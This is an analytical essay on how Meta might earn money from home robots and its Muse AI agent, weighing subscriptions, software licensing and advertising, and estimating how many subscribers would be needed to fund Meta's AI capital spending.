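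Meta's plans have also changed quickly. According to the business site Verdict, Meta in 2025 did not at first intend to build a robot under its own brand, though it might consider one later, and it had begun talks with Unitree and Figure. By the summer of 2026 it was building a prototype with Fourier, and the AI Bosworth reportedly had in mind was Muse instead of Llama. Nobody should be very confident about how Meta will charge for a robot with no launch date when its plans have changed this much in about a year and a half.

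PhoneArena's writer was sceptical for a related reason. Meta changed its name because of its ambitions for the metaverse, a shared virtual world, and has reportedly invested more than $100 billion in Reality Labs. Four years after the name change, the writer thought people were as far from living in a metaverse as ever. Someone who studied Meta's aims in 2021 could have known what the company was trying to build and still probably have been wrong about how many people would be paying for it by 2025.

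Ulanoff's accusation about motive therefore holds up better against the research reply than the prediction does. It still needs evidence that Meta wants the subscription fee as well as the foothold, and some of that evidence could appear long before a robot goes on sale. If Meta made Max 2 depend on a Muse account, for example, that would be weak evidence, since Muse also has a free tier. An internal pricing plan would be much stronger evidence.

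## Other ways a home robot could pay Meta

A monthly fee is only one way Meta could make money from home robots. Bosworth has publicly described another, licensing robot software to other manufacturers. Advertising is also an obvious possibility, since it already brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. In either case, a household could own a robot that runs Meta's software without ever paying Meta.

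### Software for other companies' robots

The licensing plan is older than Muse. *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots* (Paul and Varghese, 2025) reports that in the February 2025 memo that set up Meta's robotics group, Bosworth gave the goal as "maximising Llama's platform capabilities". A platform here is software on which other companies build their own products. Bosworth also expected the work to add value to Meta's AI assistant and its augmented reality programmes, so it is unclear who would pay for it.

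The group planned to hire about 100 engineers in the first year, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Form Team Focused on AI-Powered Humanoid Robots*. A team of that size could write software and build prototypes, but it would be far too small to make humanoids in quantity. In the same memo, Bosworth announced that Meta had hired a retail executive, John Koryl, to sell more headsets and glasses directly to consumers. Koryl's job had no stated connection with robots, though a company with its own shops could sell a robot in them.

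Bosworth was much more explicit in September 2025. He told Heath that building humanoids was Meta's next "AR size bet", which Heath took to mean billions of dollars (*Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'*, 2025). Meta was building its own humanoid, known internally as Metabot, but Bosworth said, "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers." Meta would develop a software blueprint and let any company use it "as long as your robot meets these specs", an arrangement he compared to Google supplying phone makers with its Android operating system. Engadget's *Meta wants to become the Android of robotics* concluded that licensing could be Meta's real business in robots.

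The more demanding the specifications were, the fewer manufacturers could afford to build a robot that qualified. Bosworth told Heath that a robot's hand did not need 23 degrees of freedom, or separate ways for its joints to move, and joked that two thumbs would do. If Meta's software could get good results from a simple hand, the specifications could be less demanding.

The simplest kind of licence is a fee for each robot. If a company sold a humanoid for $20,000 and paid Meta 5% of the price (an invented percentage), Meta would get $1,000, as much as it gets from 50 months of Muse's $20 tier. The household would pay the manufacturer and might not know that Meta was involved. Meta could also charge manufacturers every year for updates, and they would probably pass the cost on to owners. Owners could therefore still face a monthly fee, but the manufacturer would set and collect it.

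The comparison with Android is a little misleading, because Google does not charge phone makers for the basic operating system. It earns money from Android mainly through search advertising and a share of app spending. If Meta did the same, it might give the robot software away and make its money from a service that came with it, and Muse would be the natural choice. The owner of another company's robot could then end up paying for a Muse subscription, so Ulanoff's argument would also apply to robots Meta did not make.

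Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) compares the plan to Android and to Qualcomm's phone processors, and credits the comparison to earlier Bloomberg reporting. Qualcomm gets paid for the chips and patents in a phone, whatever the owner does with it afterwards. Meta has not said which of these two different businesses it has in mind.

It is also unclear how many robot makers would want Meta's software. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Are Meta's Next 'AR-Sized Bet'* called it silly to expect them to buy it, because they design a robot's hardware and software together. The commenter is not much of an authority, but the objection is reasonable. Software that controls a grip has to allow for how quickly the motors respond, how slippery the fingertips are and where the touch sensors sit. Common specifications would reduce these differences but not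 remove them. Tesla also develops its own software and has little reason to rely on Meta for it.

The closest precedent for Bosworth's plan is discouraging. In April 2024 Meta announced that Asus and Lenovo would build headsets that ran its Horizon operating system. It paused the programme in late 2025, before either company had released a headset, and said it would concentrate on its own hardware and software. Other manufacturers may have seen little to gain because headsets were a small market that Meta already dominated. That reason may not apply to home robots, which have no dominant maker yet.

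Meta could avoid the FCC's restriction without needing a factory by licensing its software to an American manufacturer for use in an American-made robot. Bosworth could not have known about this advantage in 2025. Licensing to Unitree, one of the companies Meta approached that year, would help less because Unitree is Chinese.

It is uncertain whether Meta still held to the plan in late 2026. In May, Quartz reported that Meta intended to open its robotics tools to the wider industry. It also described building Meta's own humanoid hardware as a core focus. The autumn accounts of Max in TechNode and TMTPost describe work towards a consumer robot and do not mention licensing. Meta does not appear to have publicly repeated or dropped the plan since May.

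Max fits a licensing plan reasonably well. Google used to sell Nexus phones, which companies such as HTC and LG built for it, partly to show other manufacturers what Android could do. Max could serve the same purpose, or it could just as easily lead to a product sold under Meta's name. Bosworth's reported remark about Muse makes the second possibility slightly more likely, because a company that only licensed software would have less reason to tie its robots to one consumer agent. But Meta does not need to choose until it has software that works, and in 2025 Heath had the impression that the company still had a lot to figure out.

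### What advertising could pay for

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 97.6%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Everything else the company sells, including headsets and paid Muse plans, brought in the remaining $1.5 billion. Meta has far more experience making money from people's attention and personal information than from charging them. Judging by these figures alone, advertising would be the best guess for how it would make money from a new product.

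A home robot could be a very good place for advertising. An Instagram advert is meant to influence what someone buys later. A robot that detects that the washing powder is running out, and can order more through Muse, is present when someone has to choose a brand. Companies would pay a lot to be the default choice. Muse already connects to shopping and booking services, so Meta could charge for a prominent place in Muse's suggestions or take a commission on what it buys, without having the robot read adverts aloud.

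Meta's advertising revenue per user is small compared with the price of a humanoid. Xinhua reports that an average of 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps each day in September. Dividing the quarter's advertising revenue by that number gives about $17 a person, or a little under $70 a year. At that rate, it would take almost 290 years to recover the price of a $20,000 robot. In 2023, Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was roughly five times the worldwide figure. Even at five times $70 a year, recovering the price would take nearly 60 years, and Meta already earns most of that money without a robot.

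Commissions would help, though not enough. An American household spends around $6,000 a year on groceries. If Meta could collect 5% of that, a generous assumption, it would receive $300 a year. That is more than the $240 it gets from a year of Muse's $20 tier, but a poor return on a machine that costs thousands of dollars to build. Advertising could plausibly pay for the service on a home robot, but it would fall far short of paying for the robot itself. People who expect Meta to give robots away, as it does Facebook, are probably overlooking how much less it costs to add a user to a website than to build a robot.

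### What a robot could record, and for whom

A robot has to observe a home to move around in it. Its cameras would record the layout of the rooms, what is on the shelves, who lives there and when they come and go. Its microphones could pick up conversations between people who were not talking to it. Max's reported five-metre range for voices would cover most of a living room. The recordings would also include visitors and children, who would not have agreed to any terms of service.

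Meta could use such recordings to train robot models or to target adverts. The two uses require different information, though people often treat them as one concern.

To train a model to pick up a glass, Meta needs video from the robot's cameras and a record of how its joints moved, how hard its fingers pressed and whether the glass broke. Recordings of failures are especially useful. The training doesn't depend on whose glass it was, so Meta could in principle remove names and blur faces first. To target an advert, Meta needs to know whose home it is and a few facts about it, such as that there is a new baby, a worn-out sofa or an ageing dog. It can store those facts as a few lines of text and delete the video. A promise to delete recordings would therefore do little to prevent targeting, and Meta could still keep years of footage for training if it promised only not to use it for adverts.

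Training may well be the more valuable use for now. Bosworth told Heath that he could see how Tesla's cars gathered enough data to learn to drive, but not how the company would get the equivalent for robots. Meta has the same problem. Thousands of robots working in real kitchens would supply much of the data it needs, which would give Meta a reason to sell early models cheaply to people who agreed to share their recordings. But robots have to be fairly useful before many people will have one in the house, and Meta needs the data to make them useful. In the meantime, human operators could steer the robots through chores, though this would let a stranger see into the home.

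### Meta's present rules

Meta has published no data policy for a home robot, so the best guide is how it treats its existing AI products. It already uses conversations with its AI for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use what people typed or said to its AI features to choose the posts and adverts they saw. Someone who chatted about hiking might see adverts for boots. People could opt out only by not using the features. Meta said it would not target adverts using conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

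This policy predates Muse by most of a year and may not apply unchanged to an agent that can read a user's mail. Muse's users can refuse to let Meta train on their requests, so Meta itself distinguishes between training and advertising. At least in 2025, it gave people less choice about adverts than it later gave them about training.

The nearest comparison for a home robot's recordings is Meta's glasses. Under its April 2025 rules, Meta stores recordings of what wearers say to the assistant for up to a year by default and can use them to improve its products. Wearers can delete the recordings but cannot turn off storage while they use voice commands. Photos and videos stay on the wearer's phone, and Meta does not train on them unless the wearer shares them with its AI or its cloud services.

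That arrangement would be hard to carry over to a robot. A person wearing the glasses decides when to take a picture and whether to ask the AI about it. A robot has to analyse images continuously to avoid walking into furniture, so almost all of them pass through an AI system. A sensible policy would distinguish between data that stays on the robot and data that leaves it. A computer like the one in Max could process most images on board without sending anything to Meta, but owners would need to know which images it did send. If the robot relied on the Muse agent to decide what to do next, the agent would need at least a description of the room.

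Muse's handling of personal information has already drawn criticism. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on internal instructions for the agent to map its users and their contacts, including people who do not use it, and to share anonymised insights across its system. *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Wired report that security researchers had found that the app extracted information about users' personal contacts. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) pointed out that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to what the agent remembers about their friends and family.

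An assistant needs some of this information to be useful. Muse cannot book dinner with somebody's sister without knowing who she is. None of these reports shows that Meta uses the profiles to target adverts, and sharing anonymised insights sounds more like a way to improve the product. They do show that Meta was willing to have Muse gather information about people who never signed up for it. A robot would meet such people whenever its owner had guests.

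### The penalties that critics cite

Critics who doubt Meta would respect limits on household data usually point to its record. SlashGear, for example, cited the $5 billion American penalty and the $1.3 billion European fine. The two cases concerned different issues, and one is much more relevant to robots.

The US Federal Trade Commission imposed the $5 billion penalty in 2019. It accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking an earlier order by misleading users about how much control they had over their personal information. Among other things, the commission alleged that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts and then also used the numbers for advertising. A robot's owner would have reason to fear similar reuse of data, since the robot needs a map of the house to move around and Meta could find other uses for the map.

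Ireland's data protection regulator imposed the European fine in 2023 because Meta had sent Europeans' personal data to the United States without adequate protection. The fine did not concern advertising, but it would matter for a robot that sent video from a home in Berlin to an American data centre. Earlier that year the same regulator had fined Meta €390 million over the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Critics mention that fine less often, probably because it was smaller, although it is more relevant.

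Xinhua reports that Meta set aside $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. This charge, Meta's largest recent one, does not belong on the list.

It is hard to say how much the penalties changed Meta's behaviour. The $5 billion penalty equalled nearly a month of the company's revenue when the commission imposed it, but at the late 2026 rate, Meta earns that much from advertising in about a week. It could afford another penalty of that size if household data turned out to be very valuable. A scandal about video from bedrooms could end a robot business altogether, whereas people who leave Facebook can come back later, so that risk might restrain Meta more than any regulator.

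### How to tell the aims apart

These possibilities would lead Meta to sell robots in noticeably different ways.

| | If Meta mainly wants subscriptions | If it mainly wants licence fees | If it mainly wants advertising or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the robot | Meta or a partner | Several companies, under their own names | Anyone whose robots send information back to Meta |
| Purchase price | Possibly low, with a paid plan required | Set by the manufacturer | As low as Meta can afford |
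| Monthly charge | Paid to Meta | None, or paid to the manufacturer | None, or a discount for sharing recordings |
| Early sign | Robot functions that need a paid Muse plan | Published specifications and signed manufacturers | Adverts in Muse, or terms that allow wide use of recordings |

A low price alone would be weak evidence, because Meta might sell a robot cheaply to gain subscribers, shoppers or training data. Published specifications would be better evidence, since Meta has no need to tell other companies how to build a robot that only it intends to sell. Adverts in Muse would show that Meta expected to earn money from people who use the agent without paying. They could appear long before any robot does, and Muse's free tier is an obvious place to try them.

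Ulanoff's phrase "hidden cost" arguably suits the advertising case best. A subscriber sees the fee on a bank statement every month, while someone whose robot sends Meta data showing that the sofa is worn out may never learn why sofa adverts have started to appear. But that person would not be paying for the AI buildout in the sense of TechRadar's headline, because the money would come from furniture companies.

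Meta could also combine these sources of income. It could license its software to an American manufacturer for a fee on each robot, include a free version of Muse that takes commissions on groceries, and charge $20 a month for a version that does more. Google similarly earns money from phones by selling handsets, adverts and online storage. Adverts in Muse would therefore not disprove Ulanoff's argument about subscriptions, and Meta could charge for a plan while still being interested in what the robot saw.

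## How Meta sells its glasses, headsets and Muse devices

Meta's Quest headsets, AI glasses and Muse Charm do not require a monthly fee for AI. All three need an account, and Meta sells optional extras, but their main functions work without a paid plan. This counts against the idea that Meta makes hardware to collect subscriptions. It is less useful for predicting what Meta would charge for a robot, which would cost far more to build and probably more to run.

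Ulanoff's argument would be stronger if Meta also subsidized its devices, selling them at or below cost in the hope of earning the money back later. The evidence that it does this is much stronger for some devices than for others.

| Device | Price | Evidence of a hardware subsidy | What works without a paid plan | Recurring fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest 3S and Quest 3 | $299.99 and $499.99 at launch | Strong: Zuckerberg announced the policy in 2021 | The headset and any game the owner has bought | Horizon+, an optional games subscription |
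| AI glasses | From $299, or from $799 with a display | Weak: a report of reduced margins on the display model | Camera, audio and Meta AI | None required |
| Muse Charm | $299 | A free year of mobile data, but nothing known about the device itself | Muse's free tier, over Wi-Fi or a phone | Mobile data after the first year, at an unknown price; optional Muse plans |

### Quest headsets

In October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the company planned to sell its devices at cost or at a subsidised price so that more people could have them. The main device at the time was the Quest 2, a virtual reality headset that had launched a year earlier at $299.

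Meta expected to earn the money back from software. It takes 30% of each game sale in its headset store. If Meta lost $50 on a headset (an invented figure), the owner would have to buy about $170 worth of games before Meta broke even. Owners pay for each game only once. Meta also sells an optional subscription, Horizon+, which offers a changing catalogue of games and has nothing to do with AI. It cost $7.99 a month when Meta launched it in 2023 as Quest+.

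The Quest fits part of Ulanoff's argument well, because Meta sold it cheaply to lead people to later purchases. But buyers knew they were getting a games machine and would want games for it, and most of what they later spent went on games they had chosen.

Meta also adjusted the subsidy over time. In August 2022 it raised the price of the Quest 2 by $100, citing the rising cost of making and shipping it. People who already owned one paid nothing extra, whereas an increase in a compulsory monthly fee would have affected every owner.

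Meta has been more willing to make an account compulsory. From October 2020, new Quest users had to log in with a Facebook account, and the company planned to extend the rule to existing owners without one. Many owners objected, and Germany's competition authority opened a case. In August 2022 Meta replaced the requirement with a separate Meta account. The episode shows that Meta will tie a device to its other services even when those services are free, and that it may change the conditions after purchase.

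Meta's next headset looks less like a subsidised one. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) describes the Meta VR Glasses, which the company announced in September, as costing roughly a third as much as Apple's Vision Pro. Apple launched the Vision Pro at $3,499, so Meta's headset would cost nearly $1,200. Meta could still lose money at that price, but it is high for a device meant to get as many people as possible to pay for something else. Meta also plans to build Muse into its virtual reality operating system.

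### AI glasses

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The glasses have cameras, speakers and microphones, and wearers can ask Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, about what they are looking at. The Meta Glasses, a range Meta introduced in 2026, start at $299. They were the first of its glasses to launch with the assistant running on Muse Spark, one of the Muse models. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens, launched in September 2025 at $799. That price included a wristband that reads muscle signals so the wearer can control the glasses with small hand movements.

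Meta's glasses require a Meta account and the Meta AI app, but no paid plan. Their launch price of $299 includes an AI assistant for as long as Meta chooses to provide it free. This is close to the opposite of what Ulanoff predicts for robots, although Meta could also be using the free service to get people used to the assistant before it starts charging.

The evidence of a subsidy is weak. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Meta had planned to charge more than $1,000 for the display glasses, then settled on about $800 and accepted a lower margin to attract buyers. A lower margin still means a profit on each pair, and companies often price new kinds of products this way.

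Meta offers monthly payments for its devices in the form of a loan. In one of its examples, a $479 purchase costs $19.99 a month for two years, almost exactly the price of Muse's cheaper paid tier. The device buyer knows the total in advance and stops paying after two years, while a Muse subscriber would pay about the same amount over that period and then have to keep paying.

Meanwhile, Meta has been building a subscription business around its apps. In September 2026 it added new tiers to Meta One, a family of plans that run from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). One of them, Meta One Premium, gives people a larger monthly allowance for AI features such as image and video generation. Meta presents it as an addition to Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and its other apps, and doesn't mention glasses. But if Meta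 tightly limited free use of its assistant, people who talk to their glasses all day would be among the first to reach the limit, and Meta would already have a paid plan to offer them.

### What Muse charges for

Meta calls Muse's $20 and $100 plans Power and Maximum, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Wang told Axios that the "vast majority" of users should be able to do what they need on the free tier. He said that for "real power users", the subscriptions "help us cover" the cost of computing. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) likewise describes the agent as free "for most of what people need".

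If Wang meant this, paid plans are for a minority and exist mainly to recover some of the cost of serving them. The published allowances are consistent with what he said, though an executive introducing a free product has good reason to emphasise that it is free. The allowances are measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* reports a free allowance of 100 million a week. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, gives 500 million for the $20 plan and 3 billion for the $100 plan.

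A hundred million tokens is far more text than anyone could read in a week, but an agent uses them quickly because it works in many small steps and may reread a web page, its instructions and its earlier notes at each one. The free allowance still appears generous enough for someone who wants to book a restaurant table and compare a few prices. A $20 subscriber who used the whole allowance would pay just under one cent per million tokens. Meta may count tokens in its own way, but at that rate its heaviest subscribers could easily cost more to serve than they pay.

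By November the prices were the same, but the difference between the tiers had changed. Muse can now telephone American businesses to book a table or argue with a cable company, and Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, reports that only paid subscribers get this. At launch, Meta had presented the paid plans as a way to do more, but free users cannot make these calls at all, however little they use the agent. Calls may simply be expensive to provide, and Owen notes that many businesses hang up on AI callers, so the feature is hardly essential. It is still the best evidence so far that Meta will reserve useful abilities for people who pay, and it might one day charge for some of a robot's abilities in the same way.

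Meta could also earn money from Muse through commerce. Wang told Axios that the company was exploring this and that Muse had no advertising. Meta said at launch that it does not share people's conversations with Muse, or the data in their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. As long as Meta keeps that promise, it cannot use those conversations to choose adverts on Instagram, so commissions and subscriptions are the more likely ways for Muse to earn money.

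Muse has grown quickly, though from a small base. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse* cites a report by The Information that more than 500,000 people used it in its first week, and contrasts this with Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which reached 100 million users in five days. Zuckerberg said in late September that "millions" had tried the agent. Сизов (2026) reports in *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* that Meta put the figure at more than 10 million in October. These figures don't separate paying users from non-paying ones, so they don't measure how well the subscriptions are selling.

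### Muse Charm as a test

Meta calls Muse Charm the first device made for Muse, which makes it the closest test of how the company might sell a robot with Muse built in. The $299 device has a small touchscreen and a button that starts a conversation. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, compared it to a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet of the 1990s.

Orders for the Muse Charm opened in the United States on 1 December 2026, and the first customers had to place them through the Muse agent. GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026) explains that a buyer asks for the device in the Muse app, reviews the purchase and authorises it. This fits badly with the Trojan horse argument, because anyone who bought a Charm this way already used Muse. The device may persuade them to use the agent more often, and Meta also seems to be preparing for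 direct sales, which could reach people who don't yet use Muse.

Meta's terms of use make signing up for Muse compulsory for Charm owners. They pair the device in the Meta AI app, then have to finish setting it up in the Muse app before they can use it. Meta does not require a paid plan, so the free tier should be enough to run the device, although functions reserved for subscribers, such as calls to businesses, presumably still need one.

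Mobile data is the one recurring cost that many owners will face. The Charm uses Wi-Fi when it can, then its own Verizon connection, then a paired phone nearby. The device comes with twelve months of Verizon service from activation. The connection may slow down after a monthly limit that Meta has not disclosed. It carries only data, so the owner cannot make ordinary calls or reach emergency services.

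After that year, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service", according to Meta's terms, quoted in *Meta Muse Charm* (Park, 2026). Meta has not announced the price. Park also wrote that Meta had not explained what would work without the plan. A day later, GeekRadar reported, based on Meta's connectivity guide, that the Charm could still use Wi-Fi or a phone. GeekRadar's account is more convincing because it follows from how the device normally connects. An owner who keeps the Charm at home may never need to pay for data, but one who bought it to go out without a phone probably will.

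The fee would most likely go to Verizon, because owners have to open an account with the carrier to activate the service. They do this in Meta's app, however, and the companies have not disclosed whether Meta gets a share. Either way, the fee would be for a mobile connection, not AI.

The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* reported before the launch that Meta would offer "user subsidies", citing one person familiar with the matter. The phrase probably refers to free data rather than a device sold below cost. Reuters' summary of the report, in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta To Price Muse Charm AI Gadget At $300* (2026), describes the offer as up to 12 months of 5G from Verizon. American carriers typically charge around $10 a month to connect a smartwatch, so a full free year might save a buyer about $120. It is not known who pays for the data. The Charm's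 manufacturing cost is also unknown, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the $299 price includes a hardware subsidy.

The Charm may also add little to Muse. Park cites Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who used one for a week to do things like order food and book a haircut. Gurman thought it offered little beyond Muse's smartwatch app and called it "version zero of something bigger". People who already own a suitable watch can get much the same thing without a Charm, so the device gives Meta very little power to make anyone pay for the agent.

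### What the Reality Labs losses show

Reality Labs loses a lot of money, but the losses alone don't prove that Meta subsidizes its devices. Meta's annual reports show that the division's operating loss grew every year, from $10.2 billion in 2021 to $19.2 billion in 2025, for a total of about $77 billion. By September 2026 the total since 2021 had passed $85 billion, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse*.

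Most of these losses cannot be a hardware subsidy, because the division doesn't sell enough. Its revenue over the same five years was about $10.7 billion. Even if every dollar came from devices that cost twice their price to make, which is surely too pessimistic, the subsidy would be $10.7 billion, or 14% of the losses. Nearly all of the rest must have gone to research, staff and other costs of developing products, many of which Meta has yet to sell.

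The losses show that Meta can pay for unprofitable hardware for years out of its advertising income. That could support either side of the argument. Meta could sell a robot below cost and wait a long time for subscriptions to make up the loss, or it could sell one without a subscription, as it has with the glasses, and decide later how to make money. Investors might be less patient with a product that cost thousands of dollars a unit, however, because each sale could add thousands of dollars to the loss.

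### Devices for "personal superintelligence"

Meta's stated reason for making devices has changed. At its annual Connect event in September 2026, Zuckerberg said he had expected virtual reality and the metaverse to reach the mass market before AI did. He said AI would be much bigger, so Meta had shifted its focus to "building the best devices for personal superintelligence". Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for a very capable AI that helps people achieve their own goals, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to become that AI for billions of people.

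Zuckerberg's statement on stage is strong evidence that Meta now designs hardware to carry its AI, whereas Bosworth's remark about robots as a "physical embodiment" of Muse reached the public through unnamed sources. But Zuckerberg was describing the devices' purpose and did not indicate that their owners would have to subscribe.

Bosworth's December comments about a phone-like device, watches and home devices show more clearly how Meta thinks a device and an agent help each other. According to Horne, Meta had made more than one smartwatch prototype without finding a good answer to why anyone should choose it instead of a competitor's, and Bosworth thinks Muse is that answer.

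Ulanoff argues that people want the robot and put up with the AI. Bosworth described the reverse, in which people want the agent and buy a watch to use it. Both can be true of different products, since a robot that clears the table is attractive without an agent, while a watch from Meta apparently needed one. The watch suggests that selling hardware with AI sometimes matters to Meta as much as selling the AI itself. In its report on the Charm, The Information mentioned both aims, to energise the hardware business and to draw people to Muse.

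Bosworth also said that many people at Meta had loaded Muse onto their old Portals, the home video-calling screens that Meta launched in 2018 and stopped selling to consumers in 2022. Portal needed no subscription either. A cheap screen in the kitchen would be a far easier way to bring Muse into homes than a humanoid, and Meta could sell one much sooner, though the employees' experiments don't show that it plans to.

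Even if Meta never charged for AI, it would also have reason to want its own devices, because on phones it depends on Apple and Google. When Apple began letting iPhone users refuse tracking across apps in 2021, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue the following year. Apple and Google also handle billing for Meta One, and app stores commonly keep 15% to 30% of a subscription. A 30% commission on a $20 monthly plan would be $6. Meta could avoid that commission on a device with its own billing, so independence from Apple and Google would also make subscriptions more profitable.

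### How the three claims fare

This record best supports the claim about an entry point, one of three in Ulanoff's metaphor. Zuckerberg and Bosworth openly describe devices as places to use Muse. With the Quest, Meta showed that it will give up profit on hardware to bring people to something else it sells. The record does not support a claim that the entry leads to compulsory fees, because devices built around Muse do not yet require a subscription.

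There is much less evidence of concealment. Charm buyers cannot find out what mobile data will cost in the second year, which is a fair complaint about a device Meta advertises as a way to leave the phone behind. But Meta discloses that there will be a charge, and owners can avoid it by using Wi-Fi.

The funding claim is the weakest. Wang connected subscriptions to the cost of computing, but only for heavy users, who pay the same whether they use Muse through a phone or a Charm. Someone who buys a Charm and stays on the free tier pays Meta once, then adds to its computing costs for as long as they use the device. Unless Meta earns something from what Muse buys for them, that customer costs the AI budget money.

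A robot could change this even if Meta kept the same tiers. Suppose it sent Muse one camera image a second for eight hours a day, at a fairly typical 1,000 or so tokens per image. It would use roughly 200 million tokens a week, twice the free allowance but well within the $20 plan. Its owner would then need a subscription in practice, even though Meta didn't make one a condition of sale. If an onboard computer like Max's handled most of those images, the free tier might be enough.

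## Whether subscriptions could pay for the AI buildout

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent about $2.7 billion a week on data centres and other long-lived assets. Its revenue from everything except advertising was $1.5 billion for the whole quarter. Even if every Meta robot owner paid for a subscription, Meta would need a great many owners for the fees to cover much of the cost of the AI buildout.

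### What Meta is spending

In September, *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* put Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 at up to $145 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta kept that ceiling in its October results but raised the bottom of the range to $135 billion. Third-quarter capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier.

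Meta has given no figure for its capital spending in 2027. It was still working on that year's budget in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). In July, analysts expected $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). These rough forecasts suggest that any subscription target based on 2026 spending will soon be too low.

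Some of this money keeps Instagram and WhatsApp running, so the full $145 billion overstates what Meta spends on AI.

### How many subscribers it would take

A subscriber on Muse's $20 plan pays $240 a year. Meta would need about 604 million of them to bring in $145 billion in a year, nearly twice the 325 million or so subscribers that Netflix had at the start of 2026. On the $100 plan, it would need 121 million. One possible price for a robot is the $499 a month that 1X charges for Neo, or $5,988 a year. At that price, Meta would need about 24 million robots.

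| Monthly fee | Customers needed to match $135 billion | To match $145 billion | To match $210 billion, a low forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 563 million | 604 million | 875 million |
| $100 | 113 million | 121 million | 175 million |
| $499 | 23 million | 24 million | 35 million |

Comparing a year's spending with a year's fees is reasonable even though data centres last much longer than a year, because Meta builds new ones every year. If Meta spread the $145 billion over five years, it would need $29 billion a year, or the fees from fewer than five million robots. That would be a sensible way to judge one-off spending. But by the fifth year Meta would be paying for five years' worth of data centres at once, so the annual bill would be back at $145 billion even if spending had stopped growing.

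A bigger problem is that these figures are revenue, not profit. If a robot cost $15,000 to build and lasted five years, that would be $3,000 a year. Repairs and customer support might add $1,000 a year, and computing $500. These costs are invented, but they are not extravagant for a machine like the $20,000 Neo. Meta would then keep $1,488 of the $5,988 it collected per robot each year, so it would need about 97 million robots instead of 24 million.

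Meta would also have to build the robots before it could collect the fees. At $15,000 each, 24 million robots would cost about $360 billion, roughly two and a half times the AI spending they were supposed to pay for. Each robot would take more than three years to earn back its manufacturing cost. A rental business of that size would leave Meta with less cash for years.

An agent on a phone is much cheaper to supply, but computing costs and app store commissions still take part of the fee. If Meta kept half of each $20 fee, it would need 1.2 billion subscribers, or about a third of the people who use its apps every day.

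### How many customers there are

The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, while IDC put the number at around 18,000. TrendForce forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Many of these robots go to laboratories, factories and shows rather than homes.

Shipping 24 million robots at 50,000 a year would take nearly 500 years. If Meta had rented out all 50,000 at $499 a month, it would have collected about $300 million in a year, enough to cover 18 hours of its capital expenditure. The conclusion would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. Even if Tesla reached the million robots a year that Musk hopes for, it would need 24 years to make 24 million.

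Chatbots have far more paying customers. In February 2026 OpenAI reported about 50 million consumer subscribers to ChatGPT. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, or about 8% of Meta's $145 billion. That revenue would go to OpenAI, which needs it for its own data centres.

Meta is starting from a much smaller base. Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that about 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

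Meta has not published how many of the 10 million pay for Muse. If all of them took the $20-a-month plan, they would bring in $2.4 billion a year, less than Meta spends on capital projects in a week. A more realistic guess is that they subscribe at about the same rate as ChatGPT's users, roughly one in 18. Muse would then earn about $133 million a year from subscriptions, which Meta spends on capital projects in eight hours.

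### How Meta pays for it now

Meta has paid for most of its spending from its advertising business. Its operations generated $97 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). In the third quarter, however, EconoTimes reports that Meta's capital expenditure of $34.91 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $32.79 billion by $2.12 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, called this the company's first such shortfall in more than a decade.

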